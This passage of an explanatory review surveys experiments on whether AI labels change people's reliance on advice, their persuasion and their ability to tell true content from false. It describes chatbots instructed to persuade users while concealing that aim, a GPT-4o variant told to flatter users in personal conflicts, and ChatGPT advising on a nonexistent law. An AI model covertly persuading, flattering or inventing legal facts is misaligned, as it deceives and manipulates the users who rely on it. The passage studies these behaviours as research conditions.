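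*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, tried a simpler version and didn't find the same effect. Its 71 participants each received 32 pieces of advice, half supposedly from ChatGPT and half from another participant, and followed both about equally often (p = .551). The thesis is weak evidence against the original result because it had fewer participants than the 104 Voorter had calculated were necessary, nearly all of them were young students, and the game showed a summary of the other player's last three moves instead of live interaction.

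These experiments don't support the idea that people generally take less advice once they know it came from AI. The clearest drop in reliance is in the sarcasm task, where people expected the average person to do better than AI. Increases are easiest to find when the alternative is advice from another layperson and the task seems suited to a computer.

### Why ratings and behavior can differ

People rate advice slightly lower on average when it is labeled as AI, but their behavior often doesn't show the same penalty. Reis and colleagues' participants, for example, gave AI-labeled advice lower ratings but saved the platform's link about as often. One reason is that people lose nothing by giving a low rating, whereas in the experiments with a bonus for accuracy, they could lose money by ignoring good advice because they disliked its source. Incentives probably aren't the whole explanation,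 because the studies pooled by Zehnle and colleagues showed only a slightly smaller penalty when choices had real consequences.

People deciding whether to take advice also compare it with their own guess, whereas a rating experiment compares the AI with another source. Suppose that your estimates are typically off by 20 and an AI's by 10. If the errors are independent and neither of you consistently guesses too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

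weight on advice = (your error)² / [(your error)² + (AI's error)²]

This comes to 400 / 500, or 0.80. If a label makes you think the AI is typically off by 12, the best weight falls to 400 / 544, or about 0.74. You now think the AI is noticeably less accurate, but your best estimate is still most of the way toward the AI's.

When people choose between two answers, trusting a source less may not change which one they pick. Someone who expects to be right 65% of the time should generally follow a source they think is right 90% of the time, and should still follow it if an AI label lowers that estimate to 80%. A small loss of trust changes the choice only when the person thinks they and the AI are about equally accurate.

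Labelling human advice as human can change people's willingness to act on it more than labelling AI advice as AI does. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, showed 100 people in the UK answers to 18 legal questions, half written by ChatGPT and half by lawyers. Participants rated from 1 to 9 whether they "would feel confident acting on the advice provided." Those who didn't know the source of each answer gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74 (d = 0.55, measured within the same people). Those who did know gave them 7.42 and 7.30, which is not a significant difference.

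ChatGPT's score was slightly higher in the group that saw the labels, so the result doesn't show that disclosure made people wary of AI. The gap closed because the lawyers' score was 0.56 points higher in that group, which resembles the bonus for a human label in some of the rating experiments. The evidence that the labels changed the gap is fairly weak (p = .04), and a follow-up with 78 people repeated only the unlabeled condition, where ChatGPT again scored higher (7.08 to 6.82). Participants also only rated the advice and didn't have to act on it.

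People can also rate AI advisers highly without changing their behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a donation decision with real money after talking it over with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations didn't differ detectably among the three groups. Since neither kind of advice had a detectable effect, the study had little chance of showing whether preferring an adviser makes people follow its advice more. The chatbots also shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, so the higher ratings reflect the content of the advice as well as its source.

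### Following right and wrong advice

Most of these experiments measure only total reliance. Vodrahalli and colleagues report how often people changed a response but don't separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. Voorter counts how often people followed the advice, regardless of its quality. The die-rolling and donation experiments have no right answer to score.

Participants' willingness to act on legal advice also did not depend on any score for its accuracy. One question concerned a ticket issued under a "Road Traffic Offenses law." ChatGPT gave advice as if that law existed, while the lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. People can prefer an answer like ChatGPT's without noticing the problem, and Schneiders and colleagues didn't test whether participants noticed it.

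Fu and Hanaki scored each piece of advice. Good estimates were more likely to improve a student's final answer when they came from ChatGPT than when they came from another student, but poor estimates were less likely to help when they came from ChatGPT. This is consistent with people giving ChatGPT's estimates more weight regardless of their quality.

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) most directly separated the effects of right and wrong advice. In the study, 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with advice said to come from either an algorithm or 100 people with expertise in facial recognition, and the advice was wrong for half of the faces. Participants received £5 however well they did.

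People agreed with correct guidance on 30.5 of 40 faces when it was labeled as AI and 30.2 when it was labeled as human. They agreed with wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40 faces with the AI label and 16.7 with the human label. Overall agreement didn't differ significantly between the labels (p = .37). Based on the reported standard errors, the AI label's effect on agreement with wrong guidance could plausibly range from a slight decrease to an increase of nearly three faces in 40, so a modest increase in overreliance remains possible.

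Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it far more often when it was right. But participants saw the guidance together with the face, without answering first, so some of them would have given the same answer anyway. An earlier group judged faces without guidance and got 67% right. Someone that accurate who ignored the guidance would agree with it on about 27 of the 40 faces where it was right and 13 of the 40 where it was wrong. Across both labels, participants actually agreed with it on 30.3 and 17.3. The guidance therefore seems to have added three or four agreements when it was right and about four when it was wrong, which suggests that bad guidance swayed people about as much as good guidance did.

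The label may also affect people differently, even though the averages were similar. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, a summary of the same experiment, participants with more positive attitudes toward AI were worse at telling real faces from AI-generated ones, but only when their guidance was labelled as coming from AI.

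## Whether labels weaken AI's influence on opinions and personal decisions

AI can also change what people think of a policy, or whether they feel they owe a friend an apology. Since these questions often have no right answer, researchers usually ask people for their opinion before and after they read an AI's writing or talk to it, and check whether a label makes the opinion change less.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message about one of four little-discussed policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand, according to the team's policy brief, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (Stanford HAI, 2025). Some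 participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy," some read that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest learned nothing about the author.

The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI-label and unlabeled groups differed by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the low end of that interval, the label would have removed about 18% of the messages' effect. Messages labeled as AI moved opinions 1.04 points less than those labeled as human, but this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

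The word "expert" complicates the comparison with no label. If "AI" made readers more skeptical and "expert" made them less so, the two effects could have canceled out. A plain "AI-generated" label might have weakened the AI's influence more, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the label's two parts.

### Showing that an effect is small

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because an experiment can be too small or noisy to detect it. Gallegos and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between the AI and human labels, so they could easily have missed a 1-point gap.

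Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Their 1,500 British participants gave an opinion on one of 60 policies, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds, and gave their opinion again. The chatbot was instructed to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Before chatting, people in the labeled group spent at least ten seconds on a page with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. Banners above and below the messages repeated this throughout the chat.

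Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. Adjusted for people's starting opinions, the difference was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23.

Before collecting any data, the researchers had decided that they would treat effects within 3.7 points in either direction (d = 0.15) as practically equivalent to none. An equivalence test then consists of two ordinary tests. One checks whether the data are compatible with an effect of −3.7 or lower, and the other whether they are compatible with an effect of +3.7 or higher:

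distance from the lower limit = (0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ 3.1 standard errors

distance from the upper limit = (3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 3.0 standard errors

To pass at the 5% level, the estimate had to lie at least about 1.65 standard errors inside both limits, and it did (p = .002). Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, −1.97 to 2.08, lies within the limits of −3.7 and 3.7.

Passing the test means only that the effect is smaller than the chosen limit, and 3.7 points is fairly generous. A reduction of that size would be 29% of the chatbot's influence, which a regulator might well care about. But the data would also have passed with a limit of 2.1 points, about a sixth of the chatbot's influence. The label's effects on warmth toward the chatbot and on how manipulative it seemed were also within the limits set in advance.

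### When the label tells people nothing new

The main explanation that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer is that nearly everyone, labeled or not, already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot.

By the rough formula from the first section, a label's effect is about (1 − p) × D, where p is the share of people who already believe they are dealing with an AI and D is how much that belief changes the outcome. In the unlabeled group, p was 0.98. Even if the belief wiped out all 12.6 points of persuasion, a label that informed the remaining 2% would lower the average by only about a quarter of a point. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how people would react to learning that a supposed human was a machine.

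In this experiment, opinions moved just as far with the label as without it, even though the banners stayed on screen as a reminder and 97.8% of the labeled group correctly remembered the label.

However, prior knowledge can't explain the result from Gallegos and colleagues. Only 31% of their unlabeled group thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the rest weren't sure. Among people who saw the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written it. The label changed what most readers believed about the author but hardly changed their opinions of the policy. In the formula, p was low, but D was apparently small too.

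A small D makes sense if readers respond mainly to the content. Gallegos and colleagues note that their messages relied on logic and evidence, which tend to persuade people regardless of who supplies them. They expect labels could matter more for AI messages that imitate personal, human appeals. A story about "my daughter's illness" is much less persuasive once readers learn that an AI wrote it and the daughter doesn't exist.

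### Arguing with a supposed human

To measure the effect of labels in conversation, researchers have told some participants that their chatbot is a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told half of the participants that they were talking to an AI and the other half that they were talking to an expert.

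Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the stated identity nor a more human conversational style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favor of a model without identity or style. A Bayes factor measures how much better one statistical model accounts for the data than another. The comparison model included identity, style and all their interactions at once, so this figure doesn't measure the strength of the evidence against an effect of the label alone.

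The deception also only partly worked. In comments at the end, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the expert condition than the AI condition (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that no one who dropped out had changed their mind.

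*Artificial Influence?*, a study of 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, used a similar design. All participants talked with ChatGPT, but some believed they were talking to a human expert or a layperson. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, people became less certain of their beliefs whichever identity they saw. Boissin and colleagues cite the same study as finding that the messages were more persuasive under the human expert label, so the label may have had some effect.

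*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer exception. The researchers recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 debate a conspiracy theory with them for three rounds. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 points with the human label.

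Ballot and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that people lose less face by conceding to a machine. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom. The researchers suggest that people may care more about the source when their own health is at stake, or may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment.

Participant selection may also have enlarged the gap. The researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that the "human" was real, leaving about 180, but did not filter the AI group this way. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would lower the human-label average from 13 points to about 9, and the gap from 6 points to about 2. This worst case seems unlikely, because the people removed resembled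 the others in age, education and initial belief.

The older evidence is mostly consistent with Boissin and colleagues' findings. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 people. AI was about as effective as human communicators at changing perceptions, attitudes and behavior, but less effective at changing what people said they intended to do.

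### Arguments that people rate lower

Other researchers do find that labeling an argument as AI counts against it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey later extended to October 2025, describes several such findings. Teigen and colleagues found that people judged the same arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human label, especially if the human was an expert. Palmer and Spirling found that readers' preference for political arguments fell slightly when they were told that an algorithm was the author. In *Label Over Logic*, the study of flawed arguments, people rated comments 0.76 points higher overall when the label named a human than when it named an AI.

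These results are mostly ratings of the argument, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured how far opinions moved. A reader can rate an argument as weak and still move slightly toward its conclusion. Noels and colleagues also describe work by Böhm and colleagues in which people rated an adviser as less competent when told it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that an AI label made a news article seem less accurate without detectably changing readers' support for the policy it discussed. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. For half of them, the article ended with the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The label lowered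 perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy differed by 0.02 points on a five-point scale (p = .62).

The experiment doesn't establish that the label left the article's influence intact, because it had no comparison group that read no article. The article may have persuaded nobody, in which case the label had no influence to weaken. Gallegos and colleagues provide the stronger test because they first showed that their messages moved opinions.

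Misleading text can also keep its influence under an AI label. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article affected readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Explaining why AI text can mislead lowered people's general trust in AI information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting the article's specific claims did.

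### Sales calls and photographs

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) offers evidence that disclosure can change behavior. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from either human salespeople or voice chatbots. Chatbots that didn't disclose what they were sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbots disclosed it at the start of the call, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

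This result fits the formula. These were voice calls from a company, made when few people expected a machine to hold a sales conversation, so most customers probably assumed the caller was human, which puts p near zero. D was also large, because customers who knew they were talking to a machine thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, and were curt with it. Their calls were shorter, which gave the chatbot less time to sell, though Luo and colleagues report that hang-ups alone don't explain the drop.

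INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the publisher's press release, lists versions in which customers only learned they had been talking to an AI after the conversation or after buying. Late disclosure reduced the loss in sales, as did customers' earlier experience with AI. Companies therefore have a financial reason to disclose late, which is why a law might require disclosure at the start.

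A fall of 80% is unlikely to be typical. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes a later field experiment in which a truck-sharing platform's chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers to offer them work. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut the chance of a response by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words such as "um" raised it by more than 5.6%, and they still helped when the chatbot had disclosed what it was. The drivers had a practical reason to listen because the call could bring them work, while the financial company's customers were hearing a sales pitch. The chatbots and the customers' experience of them also differed, so no single cause clearly explains the gap between 80% and 11%.

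Labels on AI-generated images also reduce belief in the posts that contain them. *Labeling AI-generated media online* tested labels on social media posts, some describing how the image was made and others warning that it might mislead. Taken together, the labels lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another, compared with no label. They had a somewhat weaker effect on people's willingness to share the posts. Because these averages combine both kinds of label, they don't isolate the effect of learning that an AI made the image.

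Even a label that says only that AI made a picture can help readers judge whether the claim it illustrates is true. A picture of a flooded airport is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so learning that AI made it removes that evidence. An argument for paying college athletes doesn't lose its force in the same way, because readers can weigh the reasons whoever wrote them. A chatbot's factual claims fall in between, because readers can follow the argument but usually have to trust the statistics.

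### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

A third group in the British chatbot experiment was also told that the chatbot was trying to change their opinions, which was less obvious than its being an AI. Their page had the same badge, followed by the words "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that the chatbot had been told not to mention its goal. The banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot was trying to change people's opinions.

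This disclosure cut the average shift to 6.3 points, about half the shift in the other groups. After adjustment, the shift was 6.83 points smaller than with the plain AI label (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). The chatbot's instructions were the same for everyone, and its software had no information about which page people had seen, so the extra text must have caused the difference.

| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position | Openly disagreed in the chat |
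|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

People who knew the aim argued back more, in their messages and, by their own account, in their thoughts. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder toward the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier. They stayed slightly longer, sending an average of 3.4 messages compared with 3.0 in the unlabeled group, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded.

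Participants reported their own opinions, and someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind may not want to admit that it succeeded. This reluctance would make the disclosure look more effective than it was. However, the increase in open disagreement suggests that at least part of the effect was real resistance. The researchers also disclosed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

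*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports the same conclusion. People who received the stronger of two messages portraying a chatbot as politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive afterward (d = −0.31). Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by much less (d = −0.10), which suggests they were reacting mainly to the alleged bias.

Readers who are harder to persuade do not necessarily judge better. Some of the facts the chatbot used in the British experiment may have been true and useful, and a reader who discounts everything it writes loses those too. Participants who saw the disclosure also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so campaigns have little reason to volunteer this information. Dishonest campaigns could misstate their aims, and Rauchfleisch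 and Jungherr argue that such disclosures would need to be binding and open to audit.

### Flattery about personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots about their own lives, where the danger may be sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and take their side even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives, such as having excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o. It had been told to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

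One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that such behavior harms relationships and well-being. Afterward, people rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and said whether they should apologize, make things better or change something about themselves. The table gives the differences from the group with no banner, in Cohen's d.

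| Outcome | AI label | Flattery named | Flattery and harms named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morals | less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seen as objective | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likely to use it again | less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
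| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Naming the flattery significantly lowered all four chatbot ratings in the table, but it didn't reliably change what people thought of their own behavior or what they planned to do about it.

The contrast is less sharp than the study's title suggests. The estimated drops in people's belief that they were right, 0.08 and 0.09, are nearly as large as the significant drop of 0.11 in performance trust. The researchers had decided in advance to conclude there was no meaningful improvement only if the confidence interval excluded improvements of 0.15 or more. For belief in being right, the intervals for the two flattery banners extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so neither meets that standard and a small benefit remains possible. The evidence against a meaningful benefit is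 stronger for willingness to make amends, at least for the AI label and the banner that named the harms.

The experiment also had no non-sycophantic chatbot for comparison. Earlier experiments had shown that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict, but this one can't show how much influence the banners could have removed.

Naming the flattery may have had so little effect because people felt just as understood and cared for with every banner. People can also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but assume that it is right in their own case. The warning in this experiment described a tendency and didn't identify any particular reply as flattery. In the British experiment, by contrast, people learned which opinion the chatbot would push, so they knew which of its statements to resist.

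### What one session with a volunteer can't show

Most of these participants came from paid online survey panels, whose members are often familiar with AI. Wang and colleagues instead drew their sample at random from British postal addresses, and the label again had no detectable effect on policy support. Age may matter more. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, older people were less persuaded by the AI-labeled message than by the human-labeled one (3.13 points, p = .044), although age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested.

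The studies also used topics on which people were relatively easy to persuade. Gallegos and colleagues chose questions on which few people had firm views, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. This made sense because a label can't reduce an influence that doesn't exist, but it left out the issues most closely tied to party identity. In the British experiment, the AI label made no significant difference in either the more or the less persuadable half of the policies.

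None of these experiments showed people the same label every day for months. People could stop noticing a label they see that often, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that this could happen with their disclosure of the chatbot's aim. Attitudes toward AI are also changing, but the direction is unclear. Wang and colleagues found that the label reduced perceived accuracy less among people who had first read a short introduction to generative AI, which suggests that the penalty could shrink as AI becomes familiar. Ballot and colleagues, however, think familiarity has probably made people more suspicious.

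The online experiments also required people to read the message or talk to the chatbot. In the British study, only five people in the AI-label group quit between reaching the label and starting the chat, but participants had to complete at least two rounds to finish a paid survey. A voter who gets an unexpected message from a campaign's chatbot can close the window at once. The sales calls suggest that a label may have its largest effect when people are deciding whether to have the conversation.

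## Whether a label helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

A chatbot's AI label is the same on right and wrong replies, so it can change how readily users follow the AI in general but can't help them tell which replies are right.

### When relying less on AI improves accuracy

A short formula shows when such a change is useful. Suppose people follow a share r of the AI's replies, whether or not the replies are correct, and answer for themselves the rest of the time. If the AI is right with probability a, and people alone are right with probability h, then

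final accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·h

A label that makes people rely less on an AI helps only those who would do better than the AI on their own. Suppose people are right half the time on their own (h = 0.5), and a label cuts the share of AI answers they follow (r) from 0.8 to 0.6. If the AI is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9), the label lowers their accuracy from 82% to 74%. If the AI is right only 30% of the time, the label raises their accuracy from 34% to 38%. The change in accuracy always equals the change in r multiplied by (a − h).

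The same label can help one user and harm another. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of tax questions correctly, and a label makes people use its answers 20 percentage points less often. An accountant who would get 95% right alone gains three percentage points in accuracy, while a client who would get 40% right alone loses eight.

The formula assumes that people can't tell good replies from bad ones at all, but they do reject some bad ones. It also assumes that their own chance of being right is the same on every question, which isn't quite true either. A question the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people, so someone who rejects the wrong reply may only replace it with another wrong answer.

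The formula also assumes that people who don't follow the AI fall back on what they already know. They might look the answer up instead, and this is the most plausible way for a uniform label to help. Suppose people check a share k of the replies and a check always gives them the right answer:

accuracy with checking = k + (1 − k) × [r·a + (1 − r)·h]

If the label prompts people to check 10% of replies and leaves r at 0.8, accuracy with the better AI rises from 82% to about 84%. But if the label also lowers r to 0.6, people have to check about 31% of replies to get back to 82%.

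*Labeling AI-generated media online* provides a little evidence on whether labels prompt people to check content. In its two experiments, people said how likely they were to look for more information about a social media post. An "AI-generated" label changed their answers by no more than 0.03 standard deviations in either experiment, which was not a detectable effect. These were stated intentions about posts with images, so chatbot users might behave differently.

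People might also read labeled text more carefully without looking anything up. To distinguish this from blanket distrust, researchers need to test both true and false content. Most experiments that do so measure belief or credibility rather than whether people followed advice.

### True and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi's experiments on news headlines are consistent with labels making people distrust AI content whether or not it is true. In the first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Some rated each headline's accuracy and others rated how likely they were to share it, both from 1 to 6. Labeling the AI-written headlines lowered the ratings by 0.17 points on average, and the drop was about the same for true and false headlines.

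People who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, so they could already tell the two apart to some extent. Adding the AI label did not clearly improve this ability.

Altay and Gilardi also put the label on headlines that people had written. Their ratings fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison, so readers were reacting to the label rather than to anything they disliked in AI writing. Without labels, readers rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as slightly more accurate than the originals.

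In an earlier pair of experiments with 4,034 Americans, Longoni, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) found that participants more often judged headlines inaccurate when they were attributed to AI rather than to people. As a result, participants misjudged more true headlines and fewer false ones.

Li and Yang tested labels on accurate and inaccurate articles and found no significant effect on how accurate or credible readers thought the articles were. There is also less evidence than the number of papers on AI and news suggests. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026), a systematic review of research on journalism, found only ten studies that dealt with disclosure, and few of those isolated the effect of the label.

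### Labels about origin and labels about truth

Altay and Gilardi showed another group headlines with all the false ones labeled "False". The label lowered ratings of those headlines by 0.56 points, about three times the effect of the AI label, and didn't significantly change ratings of true headlines. For accuracy ratings alone the drop was 0.58 points, which would widen the gap between true and false headlines from 1.32 points to about 1.9. The "False" label helped because it appeared only on false headlines, which required someone to check the headlines first.

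The image experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* compared several label wordings on posts that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's main claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "AI-generated" and "False" was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a label stating that AI had made the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

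These results don't show whether any of the labels improved judgment, because every post was misleading. Any loss of belief counted as a success, so a label that made people doubt everything would have scored just as well. On average, participants reported that the AI label helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true or false.

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a plain "Made with AI" label "a blunt warning." They tested a signal that follows the truth more closely by showing how much of each text had evidence behind it. Without the signal, their 81 participants rated fluent fabricated text 6.28 and true text 5.78, not a significant difference. With it, true text scored 4.15 points higher than fabricated text (d = 1.82).

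The researchers set that display by hand, so it was always correct. They separately tested an automated version on 200 AI answers. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it would score the right one higher only about 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. People can use a signal that varies from answer to answer, but a reliable one is harder to produce than a label.

### Images that accompany true claims

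An AI label should be most useful on images, because a fake photograph is poor evidence, though AI images can also illustrate true stories. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU and asked whether they believed each claim. Each combination of a true or false claim with an AI or human-made image appeared in six posts. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI images, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

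The researchers measured how well people separated true claims from false ones with a statistic called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means people believe true and false claims equally often. Unlike a simple count of correct answers, d′ shouldn't change just because someone becomes more skeptical of everything.

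Average sensitivity (d′) was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them (p = .046). For someone with no bias toward believing or disbelieving, that is a drop from about 59% correct to about 58%. This is weak evidence that labels made people worse at the task, and any loss was tiny, but the same figures almost rule out an improvement.

People in the survey took a label on an image as a sign that the post's claim was false. They correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't, but they also believed fewer of the true claims with labeled images. Their confidence in their answers didn't change. Before the survey, the researchers had considered that labels might make people think harder about every post, or at least about the labeled ones. Either would have improved judgments of both true and false claims.

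Distrusting labeled posts may be more useful in practice than this study suggests. Half of the claims with AI images were true, so the label didn't indicate whether a claim was true or false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough real posts pairing a true claim with an AI image on fact-checking sites, so they created them by rewriting captions. On a platform where realistic AI images mostly accompany false claims, people who distrust labeled posts would be right more often than they were in the study.

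### An experiment in which false posts gained

An experiment published in March 2026 found that labels can do something worse than make people distrust everything labeled as AI. In the experiment, 433 people in China each rated the credibility of eight short science posts, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate, and four repeated rumors that a Chinese fact-checking platform had debunked. The topics included cancer risks in food, washing food, heart health and eye disease. Each post was randomly shown either without a label or under a red line of text that said the content "was detected as being generated by AI."

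The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and raised the credibility of false ones. The increase for false posts was about 0.71 points (0.922 − 0.209) if their reported coefficient, −0.922, is the interaction term, as the size of the accompanying test statistic suggests. In that case, the credibility gap between accurate and false posts shrank by 0.92 points. The opposing effects are very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 213.91, p < .001).

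The researchers suggest that the label made readers think of machines as objective, which made the false posts seem somewhat more credible. They think it made accurate posts seem less credible because people expect human expertise behind a good explanation. They add that attitudes toward AI are more favorable in China than in the Western countries where most of this research takes place. Participants' own attitudes only partly fit this explanation. The label lowered ratings of accurate posts more among people with more negative views of AI. But those views reduced the gain for false posts on only one of the two topics, and didn't eliminate it there.

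Both changes moved ratings toward the middle of the scale, which would also happen if the label distracted people from the content or made them less sure of their own judgment. The wording could matter too. A red notice that a system has "detected" something suggests that someone has inspected the post, which might partly reassure readers. The experiment tested only one wording, so it can't show whether the wording made a difference.

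The choice of posts also limits the result. After a trial with 50 people, the researchers kept false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5 for credibility and accurate ones that scored above 3.5. The false posts therefore had low credibility at the start and plenty of room to rise, whereas a confident error from a chatbot is usually much more believable from the start. The result held when the researchers allowed for differences between individual posts, but eight posts can't represent science writing in general, and neither of Altay and Gilardi's experiments found such a reversal. Until someone repeats it with other posts and labels, the result is best treated as a warning that a label can make people worse at telling true content from false.

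### Bad arguments and bad medical advice

Readers can sometimes judge an argument without knowing outside facts, which makes arguments a useful test of careful reading. In *Label Over Logic*, 505 Americans rated how logical 32 comments on news stories were. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as claiming that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Ratings of the fallacious comments differed depending on the label, while ratings of the sound comments were similar across labels, averaging about 3.84 out of 5.

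| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments | Approximate gap below sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| AI | 2.53 | 1.31 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 1.25 |
| Human | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 0.47 |

People who saw the AI label spotted bad reasoning just as well as people who saw no label, and both groups did much better than people who saw the human label. The difference therefore came from the human label, which made people worse at spotting bad reasoning. People who believed that a human was the main author also finished the task about three minutes faster, which suggests that they read less critically.

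Labels may also have affected people's awareness of their own uncertainty. Without a label, participants were slightly less confident when judging fallacious comments (3.82) than sound ones (3.93). The labeled groups showed no detectable difference, though the difference without a label was already small. Participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and knew to look for them, so ordinary readers would probably miss more fallacies.

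Medical advice is closer to what people ask chatbots for, and harder to check by reading alone. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer questions from an online health platform. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers sorted the answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups.

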